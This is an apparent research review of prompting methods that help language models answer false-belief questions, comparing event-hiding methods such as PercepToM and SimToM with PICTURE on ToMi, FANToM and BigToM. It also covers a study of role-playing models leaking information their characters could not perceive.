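1. The model lists who perceived each sentence or utterance.
2. A program keeps the entries that include the character in question and deletes the rest. It does this by matching the character's name.
3. The model answers the original question from the remaining text.

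This is a form of event hiding. For Lucas, the program cuts the story to five sentences, which say that he entered the cellar, the boots were in the cupboard, the cupboard was in the cellar, he left the cellar, and he entered the porch. The model reads them under a heading that labels them as the past scenes Lucas knows about.

The researchers ran PercepToM on the five models that were better at inferring who perceived what. On ToMi's false-belief questions, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.780 to 1.000, and Claude 3 Sonnet's rose from 0.277 to 0.937. Llama-3 was the exception, falling from 0.803 to 0.744.

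Llama-3's score fell because it made mistakes in the first step, perception inference. Jung and colleagues also tested a version called PercepToM+Oracle, which used the correct perceivers instead of the model's own list, and Llama-3 then scored 0.980. Errors in its own lists also fit its accuracy of only 0.718 on false-belief stories. The correct list made much less difference to the other four models.

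### Llama-3 and GPT-4 Turbo compared

The argument about inhibition depends on comparing the full list with PercepToM+Oracle. Both give the model correct information about who perceived what, but only PercepToM+Oracle hides the events the character missed. The table also shows the scores with the plain story.

| Model | False belief: plain story | False belief: full list | False belief: events hidden | True belief: plain story | True belief: full list | True belief: events hidden |
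|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.780 | 0.723 | 0.993 | 0.739 | 0.980 | 0.885 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 0.863 | 0.993 | 0.642 | 0.854 | 0.660 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.277 | 0.384 | 0.987 | 0.894 | 0.970 | 0.987 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.803 | 0.320 | 0.980 | 0.454 | 0.810 | 0.677 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.597 | 0.607 | 0.970 | 0.743 | 0.894 | 0.757 |

Llama-3's false-belief scores vary the most. Out of 300 questions, it got about 241 right with the plain story, 96 with the full list and 294 with the unseen events hidden. The last two scores differ by 0.660 in accuracy. If that difference measured interference from unseen events, the interference would be very large.

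But the plain story also contains the unseen events, and Llama-3 scored fairly well on it. Removing those events from the plain story raised its false-belief score by only 0.177. The other 0.483 of the gap between the list and hidden events came from the list itself, which added correct information and changed the format. The list also raised Llama-3's true-belief score from 0.454 to 0.810. Both changes make sense if the list made Llama-3 more likely to name the object's current location. If all its false-belief mistakes were reality errors, it named the current location on 20% of false-belief questions with the plain story and 68% with the list.

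The scores would be the same under any of three explanations. The list may have made the unseen move harder to ignore, perhaps by presenting every event in the same way, which could still be called an inhibition failure. Llama-3 may instead have misunderstood what the names were for, or treated the list as a record of facts and answered with the latest location.

GPT-4 Turbo got about 234 of the 300 questions right with the plain story, 217 with the list and 298 with the events hidden. Hiding events therefore improved its score by 0.270 compared with the list and by 0.213 compared with the plain story. For Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral, the improvement from hiding events was larger compared with the plain story than with the list. The choice of comparison matters most for Llama-3, the only one of the eight models whose overall accuracy fell when it received the list.

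### Does the result show weak inhibition?

All five models answered more false-belief questions correctly when the story omitted the unseen events, whichever version of the full story we use as the baseline. The models' inhibition was therefore imperfect in Jeon and Lee's behavioural sense. Jung and colleagues go further and suggest that the models could not suppress irrelevant information. To show this, the comparison would have to change only the need for suppression, but it changes much more than that.

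Most importantly, the program does the reasoning that the researchers wanted to test. With the full list, the model has to recognise that only entries naming Lucas are relevant to his belief, find them and take the latest one about the boots. Event hiding picks out those entries for it. A model that did not understand how seeing relates to believing could therefore fail with the full list and succeed with event hiding, without having anything to suppress in either case.

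Hiding the events Lucas didn't see also makes the question easier. As Jung and colleagues point out, it turns the problem into a simple true-belief scenario, in which the model and the character have the same information. It is even simpler than an ordinary true-belief story, where the character sees the object in one place and then in another, and the model must pick the later place. In the shortened story about Lucas, the boots are only ever in the cupboard. This may be why four of the five models scored higher on false-belief than on true-belief questions once the program had hidden the unseen events.

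The input also gets shorter, from 12 sentences to five in the example, so the model has fewer names to keep apart. For Jung and colleagues, irrelevant information includes what other characters perceived as well as what the target character missed, and their comparison removes both at once.

Another method they tested gives some evidence that length isn't the whole explanation. In System 2 Attention, a technique by Jason Weston and Sainbayar Sukhbaatar, the model first selects the parts of the text that seem relevant and then answers from them. With this method, GPT-4 Turbo's false-belief score fell from 0.780 to 0.727, and Mixtral's fell from 0.597 to 0.357. The other three models improved by less than 0.1. Cutting text is evidently not enough if the model has to select what to cut. But we don't know how much text each model removed, so this is only a rough control.

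PercepToM also changes the format, replacing a JSON list with ordinary sentences and adding the heading about what Lucas knows. That heading indicates whose point of view the model should take. It may be the most useful sentence in the prompt, and the full-list version has nothing equivalent.

The true-belief scores suggest that format matters. When the character saw everything relevant, hiding events removes little and should do no harm. Yet GPT-4o fell from 0.854 with the full list to 0.660 with hidden events, and Llama-3, Mixtral and GPT-4 Turbo also fell. GPT-4o had scored 0.642 with the plain story, so hiding events removed nearly all the benefit of the list. The list had helped GPT-4o recognise that Lucas knew the new location, perhaps by showing his name beside the move.

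SymbolicToM, which also gives the model a selection of sentences, produced true-belief scores of at least 0.997 in all five models. Jung and colleagues suggest this is because it rewrites "Where will Bob look for the celery?" as "Where is the celery?", whereas PercepToM keeps the original question. SymbolicToM could also prevent outdated-value errors by withholding the old location from the model, a possibility they don't mention. As Sclar and colleagues describe it, the program removes an object's old location from a character's record once the character sees the object move, and gives the model only the sentences still in the record.

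The results for *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, count against a fixed inability to suppress unseen events. Jung and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt and removed nothing from the story. Claude 3 Sonnet's false-belief score rose from 0.277 to 0.880, but its true-belief score fell from 0.894 to 0.610. Llama-3 and GPT-4o improved on both measures, with Llama-3's false-belief score rising from 0.803 to 0.900. So at least these two models could do better by reasoning through the story first, even though it still included the unseen move. The gain might come from better suppression, or from working out who saw what before answering.

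### Why the conversations stayed difficult

FANToM is a harder test of the inhibition account. If unseen information were the only obstacle, models should do well once it is removed. When models were given the correct perceivers and the missed utterances were hidden, GPT-4o did best, scoring 0.571 on the false-belief sets, up from 0.006 with the full list. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.336, Llama-3 0.161 and Claude 3 Sonnet 0.058. Mixtral scored 0.039, slightly below its 0.045 with the full list.

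These figures understate how well the models did on individual questions, since one mistake makes a whole set count as wrong. A model that got each of the five question types right 90% of the time, and made its mistakes independently, would score about 0.59. GPT-4o may have been close to that level, but Mixtral and Claude cannot have been.

The low scores don't rule out suppression problems either, because FANToM's questions reintroduce some of the hidden information. If the program deletes the discussion of Linda's dog, the words "golden retriever" still appear in one of the answers to the question about Kailey's belief and in the questions about who knows this fact. Kim and colleagues gave the wrong answers more words in common with the conversation than the right ones, to catch models that just match words. A model could therefore still go wrong by choosing the answer with the most information.

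On the true-belief sets, where the returning character has learned what she missed, GPT-4o scored only 0.102 with event hiding and 0.020 with the full list. Those failures cannot come from crediting her with information she lacks, so something else must also be going wrong.

One problem is that event hiding doesn't suit every question. If we ask who knows the breed of Linda's dog, the answer depends on what every character heard, so no single character's view is enough. Kailey's view is the worst choice because it leaves out the whole discussion.

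Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CogRSI*, tested Qwen3.5-35B, a 2026 model, with its extended reasoning switched off. They took six answers to each question, scored the most common one, and gave credit for a set of FANToM questions only if every question in the set was answered correctly. The model scored 17.6% when it saw the full conversation and 3.7% when it saw PercepToM's shortened conversation for every question. It scored 23.7% when it saw the shortened conversation only for belief questions and the full one for the rest. Hiding events evidently helped the model answer questions about what characters believed but made it much worse at questions about who knew what.

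Zheng and colleagues also report that the summary from FANToM's official scoring program did not match the individual answers for PercepToM, although it matched exactly for every other system they tested. They recalculated PercepToM's score from the individual answers. It isn't clear whether the problem affected the 2024 results, but it is a reason to rely more on the ToMi figures than on the exact FANToM ones.

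### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Several controls would help to establish why hiding events worked on ToMi. Each one starts from the full list and changes a single thing.

| Change to the full list | If false-belief scores rise | If they stay low |
|---|---|---|
| Delete only the entries Lucas missed, and keep the JSON format and the other names | Format was not the main problem | Format, or the missing heading, was part of the problem |
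| Keep Ella's move, and delete other sentences that don't affect the answer | The model had too much to read | Length was not the main problem |
| Keep every entry, and add a separate list of the events Lucas knows about | The model had trouble working out which events counted | The unseen move may interfere even after the model knows which events count |
| Keep the move, but say only that Ella put the boots "somewhere else" | The named new location was competing with the old one | Competition from the new location was not the main problem |

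The separate list of events Lucas saw would be the most revealing. It would select the relevant events for the model, as PercepToM does, but leave the competing answer in place. If the model then answered "the pantry", weak suppression would be a much better explanation than it is now. Researchers would also need to check that the model had read the list, for instance by asking it whether Lucas knew about the move.

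The vague version of the move copies a comparison by Hartwright and colleagues, in which adults made fewer mistakes when a story did not specify where the money had gone. It keeps the number of events the same, but its weakness is that the cupboard would be the only location left to name, as with event hiding.

All four controls need matching true-belief questions. Otherwise a change that merely makes a model favour the original location would look like better reasoning about false beliefs.

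Zheng and colleagues ran something close to one of these comparisons. They gave the model either PercepToM's shortened story or the full story with the perceivers marked, and kept the rest of their system the same. The model scored 1.3 percentage points higher with the full story, on average across their story collections. The gain was largest, 6.3 points, on a collection with questions about what one character thinks another thinks, where deleting events can remove something the answer depends on. If this model found unseen events hard to ignore, the full story should have lowered its scores. But the system had other help, including a written principle that characters know only what they witness, are told or can work out from their own actions.

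On ToMi, by contrast, Zheng and colleagues' system scored 66.0%, well below the 85.6% of SimToM, a rival method in which the model first picks out the events a character knows about and then answers from those alone. The two systems differ in too many ways to conclude that the unseen events caused the gap.

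## Hiding unseen events, or stating that the character missed them

A system that helps a model answer false-belief questions can delete the events a character missed, or keep them and state that the character doesn't know about them. Methods designed for these questions have mostly used deletion. PICTURE, a prompting method that Jeon and Lee presented at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, keeps the events and usually did better than deletion. Jeon and Lee argue that PICTURE gets models to inhibit information the character lacks, whereas deletion only removes the need to. However, the improvement doesn't establish that the models had been failing to inhibit this information.

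### Methods that hide events

Sclar and colleagues built SymbolicToM in 2023 because they doubted that larger models would solve the problem unaided. The program tracks what each character believes and what each character thinks every other character believes. When a character walks into a room, the program adds whatever is visible there to that character's record. To answer "Where does Owen think that Liam will look for the radish?", it gives the language model only the story sentences it used to record what Owen thinks Liam believes.

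This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on ToMi's second-order false-belief questions by 78 percentage points. It also worked on stories with a new structure. GPT-4 with SymbolicToM scored 100% on three sets of rearranged stories, compared with 58%, 62% and 97% on its own. A version of GPT-3 trained on ToMi scored 98.5% on the original stories but only 32% to 68% on the rearranged sets. However, the program has rigid assumptions. It counts everyone in a place as a witness to everything that happens there, so it would treat a character "in the USA" as knowing about every event in the country.

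Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, left the filtering to the language model. They named their method SimToM after simulation theory, the view that people understand others by imagining themselves in the other person's position. SimToM uses two prompts. The first gives the model the story and some rules about what a character in a room can know, and asks which events Liam knows about. The second gives the model only the events it listed, tells it "You are Liam", and asks where he will look.

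With SimToM, GPT-3.5's score on ToMi's false-belief questions rose from 67% to 81%, and GPT-4's rose from 26% to 88%. When people, rather than the model, filtered out the events the character missed, GPT-3.5 scored 96%.

Wilf and colleagues also put both steps into a single prompt. GPT-3.5 wrote out the events the character knew about, then answered the question with the full story still in its input. Its false-belief score was only 59%, and it often answered with the state of the world. This looks like interference from the events it had just been asked to leave out. But its true-belief score was higher with one prompt than with two (60% against 51%), so part of the difference may be a change in which location the model tended to choose.

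Hiding unseen events also assumes that the story contains everything the character knows. Wilf and colleagues tried SimToM on 30 questions about more realistic texts, including a blog post whose writer wondered why a love interest hadn't replied to a message. Deleting parts of the post couldn't answer that question. GPT-3.5 correctly suggested that the person might be busy with schoolwork, but it made things up for other questions.

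### Mistakes in the filtering

Filtering a story works only as well as the model can identify which events the character knows about. Jeon and Lee inspected GPT-3.5's work on 50 false-belief questions from ToMi. With SimToM, it treated events the character had missed as known in 18% of the questions, and events the character knew about as unknown in 30%. With PICTURE, it made these mistakes in 2% and 6% of the questions, respectively.

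One of the failures was on the radish story. SimToM's filtered version kept only Liam entering and leaving the front yard, and omitted the line that put the radish in the crate. GPT-3.5 then answered "the bottle", which it could only have taken from the question, where both containers were listed as options. This counts as a reality error, even though the event that the model should have ignored was no longer in its input.

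Jeon and Lee blame the strict output that hiding requires, such as an exact subset of the story or a JSON list. Earlier research found that models reason worse when they must follow a rigid format. A model that writes freely can also correct itself. In one BigToM story, a baker, Amaury, takes a jar of raisins, and his assistant swaps it for sultanas without his noticing. Under PICTURE, GPT-3.5 first wrote that Amaury was aware of the swap. It then cited the story's statement that he hadn't noticed, reversed its conclusion, and answered correctly.

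### How PICTURE works

Jeon and Lee first ran a simpler experiment on Percept-ToMi, the version of ToMi in which Jung and colleagues recorded who perceived each event. They added a short phrase before each event the character missed. Line 6 of the radish story would become "Liam does not know that Owen moved the radish to the bottle." False-belief scores rose substantially, and true-belief scores did not fall for any model. The true-belief result is only weakly reassuring, because the character saw the move in those stories, so the sentence describing it did not change.

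The false-belief result is more interesting because the new phrase removes nothing from the story. Saying that Liam doesn't know about the move implies that the move happened, and the word "bottle" can still compete with "crate". Jung and colleagues had given models much the same information as a list of perceivers, and the average false-belief score hardly changed. With a list, the model has to infer from the absence of Liam's name that he doesn't know about the move, whereas the phrase states it. The comparison is rough, because a list and a story differ in other ways, but it suggests that the models could disregard the bottle once the text made clear that Liam didn't know about the move.

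PICTURE gets the model to write such statements itself, in two steps:

1. The model receives the full story and the question. The prompt asks which events the character does and does not know about, and tells the model to think step by step. For ToMi, it includes the same rules about perception as SimToM's prompt.
2. The model receives the reasoning it has just written and gives a final answer.

On the radish story, GPT-3.5 went through the six lines in order, wrote that Liam did not know about the last one, and answered "the crate".

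### Results on three benchmarks

Jeon and Lee used 1,000 questions from ToMi, 800 from BigToM and 1,540 from FANToM. They scored each FANToM question separately, so their figures are much higher than the all-or-nothing scores Jung and colleagues reported. Their four main models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 2, all from 2023 or 2024. They added three small, somewhat newer models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B. None of the seven is close to the strongest models of late 2026.

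The table gives the percentage of false-belief questions that four of the models answered correctly. PercepToM is Jung and colleagues' event-hiding method.

| Model | Benchmark | Plain question | Step by step | SimToM | PercepToM | PICTURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | ToMi | 64.6 | 55.3 | 81.0 | 79.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | BigToM | 41.1 | 56.1 | 70.4 | 45.7 | 86.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | FANToM | 10.8 | 49.1 | 27.0 | 25.3 | 58.1 |
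| GPT-4o | ToMi | 80.2 | 83.3 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 90.5 |
| GPT-4o | BigToM | 88.6 | 90.2 | 91.5 | 87.5 | 96.5 |
| GPT-4o | FANToM | 52.5 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | ToMi | 62.3 | 72.0 | 75.0 | 76.8 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | BigToM | 61.3 | 73.3 | 74.3 | 63.0 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | FANToM | 28.7 | 59.9 | 63.7 | 57.9 | 67.1 |
| Gemma3-12B | ToMi | 56.7 | 53.8 | 75.9 | 79.1 | 86.3 |
| Gemma3-12B | BigToM | 75.8 | 80.3 | 67.8 | 82.8 | 93.1 |
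| Gemma3-12B | FANToM | 20.2 | 29.5 | 60.6 | 52.4 | 62.8 |

Jeon and Lee give the average improvement on false-belief questions as 7.3%, which is the gain in percentage points over the best rival method across the four main models and three benchmarks. The same calculation for the three newer models gives 5.5 points. PICTURE also did best on OpenToM, another collection of stories. Its advantage there was large for questions about an object's location and small for questions about characters' attitudes. That fits its purpose, since the attitude questions often assume that the character saw everything.

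On ToMi's false-belief questions, GPT-3.5 scored 28 points higher with PICTURE than with step-by-step prompting, but PICTURE's prompt contained rules about perception that the step-by-step prompt lacked. When Wilf and colleagues added such rules to step-by-step prompting, GPT-3.5's false-belief score rose from 34% to 79% and its true-belief score fell from 77.5% to 48%. The rules may therefore explain much of PICTURE's lead on false-belief questions, but they don't explain its lead across all ToMi questions, where it scored 77.5% and step-by-step prompting with the rules scored 66.6%. Jeon and Lee report a true-belief score of 71.9% for PICTURE, although their other ToMi figures imply about 61%. Both are well above the 48% for step-by-step prompting with the rules.

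On FANToM, PICTURE made models more likely to say that a character didn't know something, including when the character did. GPT-4o's false-belief score rose from 52.5% to 91.5%, but its true-belief score fell from 89.0% to 79.6%. With PercepToM, it scored 79.4% on false beliefs and 92.7% on true beliefs. PICTURE has the higher overall score because about two-thirds of these questions concern false beliefs. If both kinds counted equally, both methods would score roughly 86%.

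### Putting the hiding back

Jeon and Lee tested whether hiding unseen events itself does harm by adding that step to PICTURE. GPT-3.5 reasoned freely about what the character knew, deleted everything else, and then answered from what remained. Its false-belief score fell from 86.0% to 81.2% on BigToM, from 58.1% to 34.6% on FANToM, and by less than two points on ToMi.

They conclude that the extra step introduces filtering mistakes. But the step also deletes statements about what the character doesn't know, and this may matter more on FANToM, where the right answer is often that someone is unaware of a fact. After filtering, the conversation no longer shows that the person missed anything. The model has to infer this from a gap in the text, while the answer options still mention the missing fact. Another of Jeon and Lee's tests suggests that GPT-3.5 could often make this inference if it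 were allowed to reason first. When they let it think step by step after SimToM's filtering, its FANToM score rose from 27.0% to 52.8%.

More elaborate hiding methods can do better. Agentic-ToM, a 2025 method in which the model calls separate tools to analyse each character's perspective, scored 64.5% on FANToM, compared with 58.1% for PICTURE, but it scored lower than PICTURE on ToMi and BigToM. Jeon and Lee note that it also takes more computation.

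*Mind the Perspective* describes RecToM, a method that hides unseen events without leaving a gap in their place. It keeps a description of the world as the character last knew it and updates this only when the character sees or hears something new. For a question about what Owen thinks Liam believes, it first reconstructs the story as Owen knows it, then works out Liam's view from that version. With RecToM, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 scored 100% on Hi-ToM, whose questions go up to four levels deep. GPT-3.5 with PICTURE had scored 36.5% on the three-level questions and 32.7% on the four-level ones. The models are too different for a fair comparison of the methods, but RecToM's results show that hiding unseen events can work.

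### Knowing the belief and predicting the action

PICTURE's most striking gains were on BigToM. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* introduced this benchmark, which has 5,000 test items assembled from the parts of 200 story templates that GPT-4 filled in. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Another sentence states whether Noor sees the swap, so, unlike in ToMi, the model doesn't have to infer what she perceived.

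A belief question asks which milk Noor thinks is in the pitcher. An action question asks what she will do, and offers one action that makes sense if she knows about the swap and another that makes sense if she doesn't. The table shows the accuracy Jeon and Lee report for GPT-3.5 on the two types of false-belief question. "Plan first" means the prompt told the model to make a plan and then carry it out.

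| Prompt | Questions about belief | Questions about action |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 69.3% | 13.0% |
| Step by step | 71.6% | 40.5% |
| Plan first | 90.1% | 21.1% |
| SimToM | 78.3% | 62.5% |
| PICTURE | 95.1% | 82.1% |

The PICTURE row averages 88.6%, slightly more than the 86.0% in the main results, but this discrepancy is far smaller than the gap between belief and action. Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 13.0% means that GPT-3.5 consistently predicted what characters would do if they knew about the change. Planning first made it very good at stating beliefs but barely helped it predict actions. Similarly, the four-year-olds in the kitten story could say where Sally thought the kitten was but sent her to the wrong box. GPT-4o showed the same pattern more mildly, scoring 97.8% on belief and 79.5% on action when given the plain question.

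Of Jeon and Lee's results, these best support the inhibition account. The model predicts an action that depends on noticing the change, even though the story says that the character didn't notice it.

However, an action question doesn't mention belief, so the model may answer without working out what the character believes. PICTURE makes it consider what the character knows. Its BigToM prompt also explains that if the story says a character is unaware of some events, she knows only the other events. These instructions supply a reasoning step the model may have skipped.

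An earlier paper, *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, reports that GPT-4's accuracy on false-belief action questions rose from 81% to 92% when the story stated what the character originally believed. The story still included the change that the character had missed.

### Does PICTURE make models inhibit?

Jeon and Lee base their case for calling this inhibition on comparing event hiding to rewriting the words in a Stroop test. Hiding removes the event that the model would have to disregard, so even a perfect score with hidden events does not measure inhibition. With PICTURE, the model still reads about the unseen move and works through it before answering.

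The distinction is correct, but the Stroop comparison also reveals a weakness in their case. People taking that test know from the start that they must name the ink color and ignore the word, so their only difficulty is doing it. A model answering a question about Liam has to work out that line 6 doesn't affect what he believes, and PICTURE prompts it to write this down. If writing it down is enough to produce the right answer, the model may previously have failed to draw that conclusion, like a person who did badly on the Stroop test because nobody had explained whether to name the ink color or the word.

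Jeon and Lee could reply that a model may infer that the character missed an event but then fail to apply that conclusion, and that an explicit statement keeps the conclusion from being lost. They describe such statements as hints for inhibition. Higher scores alone don't show whether a statement supplies a conclusion the model hadn't reached or strengthens one it had.

PICTURE also hides more than its description suggests. The second prompt contains the model's reasoning but not the original story, so any event the reasoning leaves out is unavailable when the model gives its final answer. In one example from a small Llama 2 model, a gardener called Luka expects rain and doesn't notice when the wind blows the clouds away. The model's reasoning left out the sentence about the wind and kept only the statement that Luka hadn't noticed the sky clearing. In most of Jeon and Lee's examples, though,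 the reasoning repeats the unseen event, so hiding is unlikely to account for the main results.

In more revealing tests, they replaced the question about what the character knows with other instructions and ran GPT-3.5 on ToMi again.

| Instruction | False-belief questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Asks what the character does and doesn't know (six wordings) | 82.3–83.5% | 74.1–77.5% |
| Tells the model to ignore completely what the character thinks | 76.7% | 71.3% |
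| Asks for the incorrect answer from the character's perspective | 69.5% | 68.2% |
| Makes a remark about the weather or a restaurant | 57.2–57.8% | 69.4–70.7% |

Jeon and Lee conclude that the instruction works because it encourages reasoning about the character's knowledge, whatever the exact words. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-3.5 scoring 76.7% when told to ignore the character's thoughts. Compared with an irrelevant remark, telling the model to ignore those thoughts raised the false-belief score by about 19 points but the overall score by only about one. False-belief questions make up 40% of the set, so accuracy on the other questions must have fallen by around 11 points. Merely mentioning what the character thinks seems to have pushed answers towards the object's old location, whether or not that was right.

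PICTURE's actual instruction beat the instruction to ignore the character by about seven points on false-belief questions and six on the rest. Gains on both are better evidence of reasoning about what the character knows, but they are much smaller than the 26-point gain over an irrelevant remark.

These tests also make it harder to say how much the perception rules contributed. Jeon and Lee changed only one instruction, so the rules should have remained in the prompts with irrelevant remarks. Yet GPT-3.5 scored about 57% with those prompts, far below the 79% it reached when Wilf and colleagues added rules to step-by-step prompting. Differences in wording or in the version of GPT-3.5 could explain the gap.

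Jeon and Lee examined 50 ToMi questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong with PICTURE, half about true beliefs and half about false ones. In 80% of cases, the model had misjudged what the character knew. In one story, Emma is in the lounge when Alexander moves some peas from a crate to a bathtub, and she leaves afterwards. The model wrote that she had left before the move, and reasonably concluded from this mistake that she still thought the peas were in the crate.

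In the other 20%, the model left out a necessary step. This often happened on second-order questions, because PICTURE covers only one character's knowledge. For example, on a question about where Logan thought Lucas would look for some broccoli, the model worked out what Logan knew but did not take Lucas into account.

Jeon and Lee do not report a case in which the model described everyone's knowledge correctly but still answered with the current state of the world, which would be the clearest failure of inhibition. The absence of such a case among 50 errors is only suggestive, because these errors remained under a prompt designed to prevent this failure. A model's knowledge of what really happened could also distort its judgement of what a character saw, so some of the wrong premises might themselves come from interference.

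It would be better to examine the errors that remained in the preliminary experiment. The text there correctly stated that Liam did not know about the move, so a failure to infer what Liam saw could not explain why a model still answered "the bottle".

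## Role-playing characters who repeat what they could not hear

In games and simulations, a model often has to speak as a character rather than answer false-belief questions about one, and the software usually gives it more information than the character has. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether models keep this extra information out of their characters' speech. Most did not, even when the input marked something as inaudible to the character and the model confirmed this when asked separately. Jeon and Lee reported no such case among the errors they examined.

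In one of Zhang's scenes, a character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. When a companion asks what the mechanics said, Gemma-4-31B, a Google model playing the character, replies that they were talking about a mirror in the warehouse. Zhang calls this the curse of knowledge, after Birch and Bloom's work on people.

### Twin scenes and net use

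A character could name the right object or place by luck, so Zhang wrote every scene in two versions that differ only in the fact the character can't perceive. In one pair, someone called Alex says, out of the character's hearing, that the glove is in the church (version A) or that the broom is in the stairwell (version B).

The *target* is the fact in the version the model received, and the *foil* is the fact in the other version. I(target) is 1 if the reply names the target's object or place and 0 if it does not. I(foil) works the same way. *Net use* is the average over all replies of

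D = I(target) − I(foil)

| What the character does | D in version A | D in version B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats what Alex said | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Suggests the church both times | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Says it heard nothing both times | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a model answers 100 such pairs, giving 200 replies. Its character repeats the fact in both versions of 60 pairs, guesses "the church" in both versions of 20, and admits to hearing nothing in the other 20. The character names the target in 140 replies (70%), but 20 of those are lucky guesses. The other 20 guesses name the foil (10% of replies). Net use is 70 − 10 = 60 percentage points, which matches the 60% of pairs in which the character repeated the fact.

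Net use corrects for guessing only on average, so it can't show which replies were guesses. A program scored the replies by searching for 12 objects, 12 places and their synonyms. Its scores matched human labels on 773 of 782 replies.

A model that never repeated anything would get a perfect score of zero. Zhang therefore included control scenes in which the character could hear and understand the speech, and measured how often the reply used it. Like a true-belief question, this measure of *permitted use* identifies a model that avoids repeating unheard speech by withholding everything.

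To test whether the model can work out what the character perceived, Zhang showed it the same character description and scene in a separate conversation and asked it, out of character, whether the character could hear and understand the speech. Because the conversation is separate, the answer cannot influence what the character says, but a correct answer also does not prove that the model worked this out while playing the character.

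### Foreign speech and speech out of earshot

Zhang's first study had 11 open-weight models, each with at most 40 billion parameters, play characters from a role-playing game in 96 basic scenes. In each scene, someone spoke, and a companion who missed it asked the character about it. The speech was either in a language the character did not know (Chinese, Japanese or Spanish) or in English but labelled as inaudible to the character.

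Net use was 66.7 points when the character could not understand the speech and 72.2 when the character could not hear it. Every model scored above 45 in both conditions. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise, characters named the target in only 0.3% of replies, so the information must have come from the speech.

The companion's request may have prompted some of the leaking. Net use was 81.7 points when the companion asked what the speakers had said. But it was still 52.7 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, and 50.1 when the companion asked what to do next. Characters often volunteered information nobody had requested.

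Misreading the scene explains little of this. For foreign speech, 10 of the 11 models answered the probe correctly in at least 87% of scenes, while GLM-4.7-Flash always answered that the character understood. In scenes where the models answered correctly, net use was 68.4 points, slightly higher than the overall figure. Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano often said that the character could hear speech marked as inaudible, so some of their leaks come from misreading the label.

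In a few replies, the character denies knowing something but then reveals it in the next sentence. One character says, "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

The wording of the limit made a large difference. In the main test with foreign speech, the scene listed only the languages the character knew, so the model had to infer that the character did not understand. Net use fell from 66.7 to about 45 points when a label stated this directly, and to about 34 when a plain sentence said that the character did not speak the language. Six models still scored between 39 and 69 with the sentence, so at least in those models, a missed inference does not fully explain the failure.

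### Hidden actions, private messages and where to search

A second study added actions the character could not see and private messages the character could not read. The final set of 96 scenes used invented characters with short, neutral descriptions, so the models could not draw on anything they had read about the characters. Four of the models also had to choose between two places to search. The last column of the table shows how much more often these models chose a place when the hidden fact pointed to it than when it pointed to the other place.

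| What the character could not perceive | Net use in speech (11 models) | Effect on search choice (four models) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech out of earshot | 74.7 points | 63.3 points |
| Speech in an unknown language | 35.6 points | 54.7 points |
| An action out of sight | 60.6 points | 49.2 points |
| A private message | 72.0 points | 55.5 points |

The search results matter for simulations because characters there act on information as well as repeat it. They also show that the problem goes beyond copying words from the scene into dialogue, since a character who goes straight to the church has used the hidden fact without mentioning the glove.

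Mistral-Small-24B almost never revealed speech in a language its character didn't know, but in most replies it repeated unheard speech and private messages. If models had one general ability to suppress information, we might expect them to fail at more similar rates across these cases.

Zhang also compared a list of who perceived each event with a label marking the event as not perceived by the character. The label reduced net use by 18 to 33 points for hearing, understanding and sight, but by only 3.4 points for private messages. As with Jeon and Lee's phrase "Liam does not know", models did better when told that a character lacked knowledge than when they had to infer it from a name missing from a list.

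### Larger models and commercial models

Among small models, leaking increased with size. In the Qwen3.5 family, net use for foreign speech rose from 13.9 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 82.7 at 9 billion. In the Gemma-4 family, it rose from 12.8 in the small E2B model to 69.7 in the 12-billion-parameter model. The smallest models may leak less because they understand less of the speech. The largest Gemma model scored 45.7 when given only the list of languages, but 3.1 when given a label stating that the character did not understand.

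Five of the six commercial models rarely leaked. Leakage was at most 1 point in all four main conditions for GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, at most 5.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, and at most 9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All of them used permitted information in about 99% of control replies, so they weren't avoiding leaks by refusing to answer.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception. The direct label made leaks less common for most models, but Sonnet scored 35.8 points with it and 26.0 with the list of languages. Zhang had set the commercial models to reason as little as their settings allowed. With high reasoning effort, Sonnet's score with the list fell from 26.0 to 3.0, and its characters still reported everything they were entitled to know. Zhang ran no other commercial model at high effort.

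Scale alone doesn't explain the commercial models' success. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, scored 71.2 points for foreign speech and 78.3 for unheard speech, much like the smaller ones.

### The effect of input format

Gemma-4-31B's characters leaked unheard speech at 51 points in the first study and at most 4 in the second. The limit was the same in both, but Zhang had written the input differently. To find out which difference mattered, Zhang started with the second study's format and replaced the opening instructions, character description, scene data layout, and companion's question, one at a time, with the first study's versions.

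The table gives net use of unheard speech, in points, for some of the models. I leave out the opening instructions, which made little difference to most models.

| Model | Original format | New layout | New description | New question | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 62 | 1 | 14 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9 | 19 | 68 | 9 | 78 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 31 | 87 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
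| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.5 | 8.9 | 15.1 | 9.4 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not tested | 21.4 |

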